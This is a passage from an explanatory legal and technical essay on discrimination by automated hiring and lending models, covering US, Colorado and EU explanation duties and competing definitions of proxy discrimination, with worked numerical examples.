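The greatest obstacle in the United States is that disparate treatment requires intent. The most helpful precedent is *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that firing someone for being gay violates Title VII's ban on discrimination because of sex. The test for a but-for cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the decision.

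That test suits a model well, because one can rerun the program with one detail changed. The Court also said that a decision can have several but-for causes, so an employer cannot avoid liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. It added that not knowing an applicant's characteristics is not always a defence, and gave the example of an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer that refuses everyone who ticks the box discriminates, even if it never learns whether a given applicant is Black, Catholic or both.

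However, the employer in that example wrote the form, and under *Bostock* an employer violates Title VII when it "intentionally treats a person worse because of sex". This could mean only that the employer must intend to reject the applicant and that her sex must be a but-for cause of the rejection. Title VII would then cover the weight on girls' schools if changing her sex, and with it the kind of school she attended, would change the result. It could instead mean that the employer must intend to reject her because of her sex, and then Title VII would not cover the weight. The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because the employers in *Bostock* knew why they were firing people. The statement in *Teamsters* that proof of a discriminatory motive is critical supports the second reading, as does the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a protected trait must be a "conscious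 factor" in a credit decision.

A plaintiff has a stronger case if the model takes sex as an explicit input. The employer in *Manhart* was liable without any hostile motive, and in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991) the Supreme Court said that a good motive does not make an openly sex-based policy neutral. An employer that knowingly uses a model with sex as an input has arguably adopted such a policy, even if training determined the weight of that input.

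The law is less clear when an employer discovers that a model relies on a hidden protected ground and keeps using the model. Under the constitutional test from *Feeney*, knowing that a tool selects more men does not make the employer's bias intentional. But an employer that knows the tool deducts points for the word "women's", and still relies on the score, is close to deliberately applying a sex-based rule.

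*Bostock* offers little help to Black applicants whom the lender's model rejects without using race, because changing their race alone would not change their scores.

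## The case for requiring explanations of automated decisions

The applicant rejected by the warehouse company knows only that she did not get the job. To use any of the rules described so far, she would have to find out why the system gave her a low score or how it scored everyone else. Some lawmakers would therefore require the employer to tell her that it used an automated system and to explain the reasons for the decision. She could then correct mistakes and would be more likely to notice if the decision was based on a forbidden ground.

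An employer can comply with a duty to explain by accurately describing a harsh or lopsided rule, because the duty does not set a standard for which decisions are wrong. It therefore fits most naturally alongside discrimination law, although Colorado recently replaced a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to explain.

### What a statement of reasons is for

Congress accepted the case for explaining credit decisions in 1976, when it extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to cover race and gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. The Senate committee called this right "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose" of the law, reasoning that lenders that have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. The committee also expected applicants to learn what they could improve and to correct any false information the lender had used.

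False information is common. For a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC had 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a quarter found at least one mistake that could matter, and for about 5% the corrections were large enough to move them into a better risk category.

Discrimination law does little about such mistakes. Suppose the warehouse company's software misreads the dates on a woman's résumé and records a two-year employment gap that never happened. The model then rejects her because of the gap. Her sex played no part, and the software may misread men's résumés just as often. If a letter tells her she was rejected for a gap in 2022 and 2023, she can quickly correct the error. Otherwise she may apply to another employer that uses the same software and be rejected again.

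### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, it must give a statement of reasons called an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and must either state the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

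Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually scored, even if their relevance is obscure. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the firms that compile files on consumers, also requires a lender that relies on such a firm's credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

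The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022, it said that the law makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender may not use a model if it cannot identify the specific reasons for the model's decisions. In 2023, it said that a lender may not simply tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should say what kind of shop or purchase was responsible. The lender in Banks and colleagues' example, whose model used shops, banks and census tracts, would have had to tell customers when these were reasons for a decision against them.

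The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and its new Regulation B no longer contains the effects test, so a lender may reasonably doubt that the bureau would enforce the stricter points in the circulars. But the statute and Regulation B themselves still require specific reasons, and a rejected applicant can sue a lender that does not give them.

### Choosing the main reason

A denial based on even a simple scorecard can have more than one true "main reason", depending on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose a lender awards points for payment history, income and time in the current job, and requires 90 points in total. An applicant gets 55. To identify the main reason for her denial, the lender could compare her points on each factor with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed.

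| | Payment history | Income | Job tenure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Average, all applicants | 50 | 25 | 15 | 90 |
| Average, those who just passed | 45 | 18 | 30 | 93 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| Shortfall against those who just passed | 5 | 8 | 25 | 38 |

She falls furthest behind on income when compared with all applicants, but on tenure when compared with those who just passed. The commentary on Regulation B expressly allows both comparisons, as well as any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender could list all three factors here, but with a scorecard of a dozen or more it would leave some out, and the choice of baseline would then determine which ones the applicant hears about.

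The two answers suggest different remedies, and neither would be enough alone. Raising her income points to the average for all applicants would bring her total to 70, and raising her tenure points to the average for those who just passed would bring it to 80. To pass, she would need to do both, which would bring her total to 95. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her this.

The choice also affects whether she suspects discrimination. Suppose she has been in her job for only a few months because she stopped work to look after a child. She might ask whether the scorecard disadvantages mothers if the letter names job tenure, but probably not if it names income. More complex models raise the same problem, because a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output, usually measures those shares against a baseline too.

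### Using credit-reporting law against hiring scores

US employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they rejected them. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in a California court in January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik seek some of the benefits of such a duty through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold's software scores job applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. The plaintiffs allege that the company draws on information about them from outside their applications, and that its scores and profiles are consumer reports. The claim that they are consumer reports is plausible because the Act's broad definition includes information about a person's character or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring.

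If the plaintiffs are right, an employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining the report and show her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She could dispute errors, and Eightfold would normally have 30 days to investigate. Applicants could sue for wilful violations without proving a financial loss and recover between $100 and $1,000 each, so a company that has scored millions of applicants could owe a large total. They would not have to show that the scores disadvantaged a protected group.

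Much depends on whether Eightfold assembles or evaluates information in order to report on people, or only supplies a tool that employers run on their own data. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. Workday similarly argued in *Mobley* that it was only a software vendor. In 2024 the CFPB said in a circular that the Act can cover algorithmic scores of workers, which would have helped the plaintiffs, but it withdrew the circular in 2025.

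A win would give applicants less information than a lender's notice does. The employer would have to show the applicant the report but would not have to say which parts of it mattered. If Eightfold gave her a 2 based on accurate information, she would have nothing to correct. The Act does not require an agency to disclose its scores when someone asks for her file, although the copy the employer shows her would include any score the agency had reported.

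### Colorado's change of model

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' effects regularly. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it before it took effect.

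The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on May 14. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it dropped provisions including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes. It is due to apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

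The new act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. A deployer must disclose beforehand that it uses the system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send that person a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. The deployer must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

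She can then ask to correct false data, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the system. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and may not default to the system's output. But the applicant has no right to correct a score or a prediction. In the warehouse example, she could have the false employment gap removed from her record, but if the gap were real, she could only hope that the reviewer gave it less weight than the model did.

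The 2026 act requires less explanation than the 2024 law it replaced, although supporters present it as a transparency law. The 2024 law required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The 2026 act entitles the human reviewer to know the main factors behind the output, but does not expressly give the applicant the same right. A company could tell an applicant only that an automated system scored her application and a recruiter used the score, and arguably satisfy the act.

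The attorney general's office, which has to write the detailed rules, tried to close this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft on August 11, would require the principal reasons "with specificity". If one of those reasons is a score, the letter would have to state it, for example by telling a tenant that she must pay a larger deposit because her predicted risk of damaging property is 82 out of 100. If the reason is an inference, the letter would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. A deployer that could not explain how its system influenced the decision would not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) points out that a hiring tool would therefore become unusable in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons for each result.

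A company could object that the attorney general has added a duty that the legislature left out. The office can reply that the act directs it to clarify the content of these letters and to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". That argument is respectable, but it would be safer if the statute included the word "reasons".

The office issued a revised draft on October 6 that satisfied neither side. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects to a presumption that a system materially influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw an output about the person and the decision agreed with it. A careful recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently would trigger the presumption. The objection is fair, but the draft lets the company rebut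 the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the case independently. Crenshaw also warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. That risk is greatest for inputs that are easy to fake, such as keywords in a résumé, and much smaller for rent payments or years of experience.

The privacy group EPIC told the office that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that naming a type of data does not give a reason. An applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. By this standard, the August draft was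 too lenient when it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Violations carry fines of up to $20,000 each, National Law Review reports, but until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before it can be fined. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. An applicant who receives a useless letter therefore depends on an office with very little money for this work to pursue the matter.

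The act leaves existing discrimination law in place, but the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains is gone. The act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable for discriminatory decisions under state law, and divides the liability according to fault. It also cancels most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, which limits an employer's ability to pass its losses to its vendor.

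California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act and give people more information, but about fewer systems. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the rules let people see a system's output and how it processed their data. But they apply only to larger businesses and others that handle a lot of personal data, and only when no human is properly involved in the decision. Colorado's act has no size threshold and also covers systems that only guide or assist a human.

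### Explanations under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually have a human intervene and can contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. Companies could often avoid the question by having an employee sign off on the machine's decision.

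In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, nobody would owe her a proper explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores largely determine which job applicants a recruiter sees.

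In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court said what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. An algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the applicant in the scorecard example, this would show that neither a higher income nor a longer tenure would have been enough alone, which neither version of the American notice has to mention. If a company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's.

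The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a human takes part in the decision. People can ask the organization using a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness count as high-risk. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so applicants will probably get little use from the right before then. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed the restriction on decisions made without a human. A company can now make most such decisions if it informs the person and lets them object and reach a human.

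### What an accurate explanation can leave out

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that laws of this kind solve only part of the problem. They distinguish a model that nobody can understand from one whose rules are clear but make no obvious sense. An explanation can fix the first defect. For example, a borrower can learn that the lender's model counted her bank and her census tract against her. She still will not know why people with that bank and address default more often, if they do, or whether the model is mostly using these facts as a proxy for her race.

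People usually judge a reason by whether it sounds relevant. Selbst and Barocas point out that this is a poor test for machine learning, which is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected. For example, the age of a car may predict loan default for an innocent reason even though it sounds irrelevant. The test can also miss problems with criteria that sound sensible, such as job tenure, which may exclude mothers.

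Individual reasons are even less useful for detecting disparities. If the warehouse company's model rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap, as in the earlier example, 150 of the 500 women and 100 of the 1,000 men would get the same accurate letter, giving the gap as the reason. No recipient could tell from the letter that women were three times as likely as men to get one.

Defenders of explanations can accept all this and reply that a letter is only meant as a start. If the employment gap is listed as the reason in her letter, an applicant can identify the specific practice she needs for a disparate impact claim under Title VII. A lawyer or a state agency could also collect many such letters and ask the company for its figures.

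Defenders can also argue that requiring explanations changes what companies do before they reject anyone. Colorado's August draft includes the example of an employer that turns someone down after inferring her socioeconomic status from her job history and where she lives. Few employers would want to put that in a letter, and some would drop the inference instead. This is probably true of reasons that look bad in print, but the requirement does not help with a reason like job tenure, which an employer can state without embarrassment. The argument also depends on the stated reasons being the real ones, which is hard to verify for a complex model.

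Selbst and Barocas propose that companies document both how a model works and how they built it, including why they chose a particular outcome to predict and what alternatives they considered. A reader could then ask whether job tenure was in the model because it predicted performance or because nobody had questioned it. The impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 law would have produced some of this information.

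## When a neutral factor is a proxy for a protected characteristic

Whether a lender's model used a borrower's census tract as a stand-in for her race depends partly on what counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, points out that a programmer who wants to remove every racial proxy from a model's data must first define the term, and that the definition is "far from obvious".

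### Three meanings of proxy discrimination

In the narrowest sense, a proxy is a factor that someone picks to exclude a group. Lenders that practised redlining refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, which let them turn away Black customers without mentioning race. Even the Office of Legal Counsel's credit opinion treats this as intentional discrimination.

In the broadest sense, a proxy is any factor that correlates with membership in a group. By that definition, a zip code is a proxy for race in every segregated city, regardless of how a model uses it.

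Many lawyers use "proxy" to mean a factor that helps a model predict only because it tracks group membership. A model can come to rely on such a factor without anyone choosing it, because training picks up whatever improves the predictions. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so. The definition covers redlining, where the harm was the aim, but also the practices of a firm that only wants accurate predictions.

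Their main example is a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Its members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the model already included everyone's genetic results, adding group membership would probably not improve its predictions of future claims, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if most of the people who pay more are Black, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The same factor can therefore be a proxy for one protected characteristic and not for another.

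### Two worlds that look the same to the model

An example shows why it is hard to tell a stand-in from a mere correlate. Suppose a lender has data on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, but does not record anyone's group. Some of the borrowers have a feature, Z, such as an account at a particular bank. The table gives two possible sets of default rates.

| | A with Z | A without Z | B with Z | B without Z | All with Z | All without Z |
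|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Default rate, world 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Default rate, world 2 | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 12% |

In world 1, 20% of B's members default, compared with 10% of A's, and Z makes no difference within either group. Z predicts default only because 400 of the 500 people who have it belong to B, so the default rate among people with Z is (100 × 10% + 400 × 20%) / 500 = 18%. In world 2, Z predicts default equally well in both groups, and knowing someone's group doesn't improve the prediction once the lender knows whether they have Z.

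A model without access to group membership can learn only from the last two columns, which are the same in both worlds. With a cut-off of 15%, it refuses everyone with Z in both worlds, which is 20% of A and 80% of B. It also works equally well in both, reducing the default rate among the people it accepts from 15% to 12%.

The lender can tell the worlds apart only with data on group membership, and needs a fair amount of it. In each of the four groups of borrowers, the worlds differ by only eight defaults. Among members of A with Z, for example, there are 10 defaults in one world and 18 in the other. The number of defaults in a group typically varies by three or four by chance, so a lender with a tenth as many records could easily mistake one world for the other.

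Many real cases probably lie between the two. Suppose members of A default at 14% with Z and 11% without, and members of B at 19% and 16%. The blind model again finds 18% and 12%. The gap it finds has two parts:

blind gap = b + c × (0.8 − 0.2),

where b is the gap between people with and without Z in the same group, c is the gap between the groups among people who are alike in Z, and 0.8 and 0.2 are B's shares of the people with and without Z. In this mixed world the blind gap is 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 percentage points, and half of it comes from group membership. In world 1 all of it does (0 + 10 × 0.6), and in world 2 none of it does (6 + 0). Economists call the second term omitted variable bias.

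The comparison shows where a factor's predictive power comes from, but not whether that source is just, so World 2 may still be unfair. Members of B may use that bank because other banks turned their parents away, and Z may predict default only because it tracks low savings.

In world 1, the reason B defaults more often also matters. Prince and Schwarcz separate three cases. In the first, the protected trait causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease. An insurer's algorithm that is barred from using the genetic test will tend to use proxies for it, such as family history or visits to a support group's website. In the second, the trait is correlated with a cause that nobody can measure well. In the third, it is correlated with something measurable that the firm has not collected, such as savings.

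More data can help. If the lender added applicants' savings to the model, Z and group membership might no longer help predict default. Similarly, laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records can backfire because some employers may guess from race instead. But collecting more data reduces applicants' privacy, and the extra fields may also let a model track group membership more closely.

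### Formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to make the idea precise enough to test. Write G for a person's group, Z for the neutral feature, Y for the true outcome and Ŷ for the model's output. In the pure case of a stand-in, Z predicts the outcome, but not among people of the same group:

P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | Z, G) = P(Y | G).

This holds in world 1. In world 2, P(Y | Z, G) = P(Y | Z), so it is the group that adds nothing.

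Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model's program instead. They search for a component, X, that is strongly associated with the protected class and also influences the output. They measure association by

d(X, G) = 1 − [H(X | G) + H(G | X)] / H(X, G),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when a randomly chosen person's value of X replaces the applicant's own. A model has proxy use if some component exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures.

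The association has to run in both directions. Enough inputs taken together nearly always predict a person's race, so most models would fail a one-way test. For example, a bank that lends only in two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, would fail because zip code predicts race, even though its lending rule does not sort people by race.

Looking inside the program also reveals proxy use that may not show up in its results. Suppose a bank offers loans to people in white zip codes and, elsewhere, to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers may show no association with race, even though one step of the program uses zip code to separate white applicants from Black ones.

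In the lending example, if the component is Z itself, the association is about 0.16 and the influence is 0.5, because two people drawn at random differ in Z half the time. These figures are the same in both worlds because neither measure depends on who defaults. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge whether a particular proxy use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

Other definitions rely on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed two conditions in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017). One forbids paths that run from the protected trait through a proxy to the decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

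P(Ŷ | do(Z = z)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z = z′)) for all values z and z′,

where "do" means setting the feature by intervention rather than observing it. If giving someone an account at the bank would change the prediction, the model fails.

The other condition allows a path from trait to decision only if it passes through a "resolving" variable, which the trait influences but the analyst accepts as legitimate. A qualification might be a resolving variable. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the mobile game Candy Crush as an example of a variable that is not resolving, in a model that uses it only to approximate a person's sex.

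Matt Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), ask whether the prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group, with everything that follows from membership changed as well. In symbols, for a person with features x in group g,

P(Ŷ_{G←g} = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′} = y | X = x, G = g),

where the subscript sets the group to its actual value, g, or to the alternative, g′. This is more demanding than changing one field in a file. If belonging to B makes people more likely to bank where they do, many members of B with Z would not have had it as members of A, and the lender's model fails. But nobody can observe what a person would have been like with another race from birth, so the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions. The conditions proposed by Kilbertus and colleagues have a similar weakness, as they require a correct graph and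 a decision about which variables to forbid.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares definitions like these by breaking them into simpler relationships, such as whether a factor can predict group membership, whether the model uses the factor, and whether its ability to predict membership explains why the model uses it. The main definitions lead to different conclusions about the lending example.

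| What makes Z a proxy | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone chose it to exclude B | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose |
| It correlates with the group | Yes | Yes |
| It predicts because it tracks the group (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No |
| It is associated with the group and influences the output (Datta and colleagues) | Depends on the thresholds | Same as world 1 |
| It lies on a forbidden causal path (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Yes, if the analyst labels it a proxy | Same as world 1 |
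| The output would differ if the person had belonged to the other group (Kusner and colleagues) | Yes, if membership affects Z | Same as world 1 |

Correlation alone is too broad a criterion for calling a factor a proxy. Tschantz describes a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia using a genetic test for the sickle cell variant. The test result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that the model uses it as a proxy for race. Correlations also depend on the population measured. A feature might correlate with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, and the developer may have sold the model worldwide.

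Tschantz concludes that no definition is clearly the right one, and that attempts to eliminate proxy discrimination as such will either use an artificially narrow concept or forbid almost all classification. That may be too pessimistic for lawmakers, who must often choose among imperfect definitions. The stand-in definition has one practical advantage because it is the only one in the table that distinguishes models that work because of group membership from models that do not.

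Why using a stand-in is wrong still needs explaining, since in world 1 members of B do default more often. Prince and Schwarcz answer that a ban on using a predictive trait is meant to prevent certain outcomes, and a stand-in produces much the same outcomes. The Supreme Court's pension ruling in *Manhart* supports them, since it rejected a generalisation that was true. Tschantz reports that Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole are more hesitant. They think one purpose of banning accurate generalisations is to avoid reinforcing negative attitudes, which open use of race does but a hidden correlation may not.

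### Why deleting fields does not work

Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that deleting a protected characteristic from the data no longer achieves much, because the remaining fields often contain the same information. She used mortgage application records from the Boston area to test how well age and marital status, which lenders may not hold against applicants, could each be predicted from the other fields. Her model scored 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.90 for marital status. These scores are the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen older applicant above a younger one, or a married applicant above an unmarried one, so guessing would score 0.5. The records contained mostly traditional lending variables, and richer data would probably allow more accurate predictions.

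This is strong evidence that a model can recover a protected trait, but not that any particular model relies on it. In the lending example, guessing that everyone with Z belongs to B is right 80% of the time in both worlds, but the lender's model depends on that fact only in world 1.

Deleting the protected characteristic from the data can also make disparities worse, as Gillis notes. Suppose frequent moves are a sign of financial trouble in group A, while people in group B often move for seasonal work and repay as well as anyone else. A model that received everyone's group could count moves against members of A only. Without that information, it learns the average relationship between moves and repayment and counts moves against members of both groups.

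If the lender deletes Z as well, weaker correlates can replace it. If several features each appear in 30% of A's files and 70% of B's and are otherwise unrelated, each alone identifies someone's group correctly 70% of the time. A majority vote of three such features is right 78% of the time, almost as often as Z, and a vote of nine is right 90% of the time. None of them would look like much of a proxy on its own. Prince and Schwarcz expect algorithms to combine data such as location, web browsing and shopping in ways that nobody would recognise by reading the list of inputs.

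Deleting every field that correlates with a protected characteristic would solve this, but it would leave very little to predict with, because income, education, job history and address all correlate with race in the United States. In world 2, the lender would also lose a feature that predicts equally well for both groups, and would have to assign everyone the same 15% risk.

A stricter alternative is to allow only inputs a regulator has approved. Prince and Schwarcz consider this promising for some markets, though they doubt that loans are important enough to justify such a large change. Gillis objects that the familiar variables a regulator would probably approve can also be proxies. Income, for instance, partly reflects discrimination at work. A short list of approved inputs would also make predictions less accurate, and could shut out people who look risky on traditional measures but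 would repay their loans. Her objection seems strong for credit, where new data might help people with little formal credit history, and weaker where the extra data mostly record what people buy or watch.

Gillis would have regulators examine a model's outputs instead, even to enforce the rule against disparate treatment. To find proxies, a regulator would need repayment records by group as well as refusal rates, because refusal rates are the same in worlds 1 and 2. Repayment records become scarcer once the model is in use, because a lender that refuses everyone with Z gets no new repayment records for them.

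### Including the protected characteristic in training

A lender can stop a neutral factor from acting as a proxy by including the protected characteristic when it trains the model. Prince and Schwarcz recommend this method, which the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor described in 2011. The lender first trains the model with group membership as an input, so that the neutral factor's weight reflects only what it predicts within groups. When the lender scores applicants, it replaces each person's group membership with the population average, so that nobody's own membership affects the result.

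In world 1, training gives

risk = 10% + 0 × Z + 10% × B,

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for others. Half the borrowers belong to B, so the lender enters 0.5 for everyone, and every applicant gets a risk of 15%. Z has lost all its power, and the lender must find other inputs or treat everyone alike. In world 2, training gives 12% + 6% × Z, and the scores do not change.

The method removes proxy power but can leave disparities in place. In world 2 the lender still refuses 20% of A and 80% of B. In the mixed world the corrected scores are 16.5% for applicants with Z and 13.5% for those without. The gap has halved, but the cut-off is 15%, so the lender refuses the same people as before.

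Kilbertus and colleagues found a related reason to let a model use the protected trait. Suppose a test score reflects skill, which an employer may consider, but also runs α points higher for one group because of how the questions are worded. A model that gives the score a weight of λ can cancel this advantage by subtracting λα for members of that group. A model that may not use group membership can avoid the advantage only by ignoring the score, which also discards the information about skill.

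The method requires data on race or health that the lender may not have or may not be allowed to collect. A lender that learns how well a protected trait predicts default may also be tempted to use that trait. And as Prince and Schwarcz acknowledge, someone could challenge the method itself as discrimination, because it uses the protected trait to set the weights.

The comparison can also mislead. Tschantz points out that some training methods, such as ridge regression, divide the weight among inputs that carry the same information. If Z and group membership always went together, such a method would give each half the weight. An auditor who started with Z would conclude that it was a proxy for group membership, and one who started with group membership would conclude that it was a proxy for Z. To tell which was right, they would need to know why borrowers default, which the data alone do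 not show.

### Bans on named proxies

Legislators sometimes avoid the problem of defining a proxy by naming specific ones. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from considering a person's genetic test results, as well as family medical history and use of genetic counselling. Some states forbid insurers to use credit scores or zip codes. In 2019 New York and California extended their definitions of race to include hair texture and hairstyles such as braids, locks and twists.

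Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act's provisions on AI in employment have forbidden employers to "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Employers may still use zip codes in other ways, so whether a use is legal depends on what counts as a proxy. Suppose an employer's model uses applicants' zip codes because people with long commutes tend to quit. The employer has complied if only deliberate proxies count, but has broken the law in any segregated city if every factor correlated with a protected class counts. Under the stand-in definition, the answer depends on whether people from distant zip codes quit more often than others of the same race, which the employer can find out only by collecting data on race.

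The text is ambiguous, but the stand-in reading is probably the most sensible. A ban on only deliberate proxies would add little, because disparate treatment law already forbids them. And Illinois could have left out the words about proxies if it had wanted to forbid every use of zip codes.

An outright ban is easier to enforce, since an investigator only has to check the list of inputs. It can work well when people make the decisions. According to Prince and Schwarcz, in the first ten years of the genetic law no reported employment case depended on a test result, and plaintiffs relied on the parts about family history and privacy instead. Such a ban is much less effective against a trained model, because the algorithm can switch to the next-best substitute. A model without zip codes may still have the applicant's last employer, school and phone area code. A ban also removes the factor in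 cases like world 2, where it was not a proxy for anything.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead cap a variable's proxy power and adjust the cap as courts and developers learn more. In the lending example, one could measure proxy power as the share of the gap that comes from group membership, which is 100% in world 1, 50% in the mixed world and zero in world 2. A cap would apply even to factors that no legislator thought to name, but it would be hard to enforce for a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs, because the share credited to each input depends on which others are in the model.

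### Proxies in language models

The definitions fit language models less well. A statute that names a few proxies cannot cover every hobby, club, dialect or turn of phrase in a résumé that might reveal the applicant's group. Banks and colleagues expect the risk of proxy discrimination to grow as developers train models on images, audio and video as well as text.

An employer also cannot retrain someone else's language model with and without applicants' sex, but it can treat the model's rating as Z. To do this, it would record the rating, sex and later performance of everyone it hires. If highly rated employees do better overall, but not when the employer compares women with women and men with men, the rating was a stand-in for sex. The comparison covers only the people the employer hired, and it relies on supervisors' reviews, which may be biased.

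A language model can also respond to a sign of sex or race that doesn't predict job performance. It may mark down applicants from a women's college because of an association in its training text, even if the college's graduates do the job as well as anyone. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would miss this unless someone intended the effect, because it requires the factor to be useful to the employer. The definition from Datta and colleagues fits better, since it requires only that the factor be associated with the protected characteristic and influence the decision. However, their method of searching a program for such components works on formulas and decision trees, and nobody can read a language model's billions of weights in the same way.

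### What each position says about the two worlds

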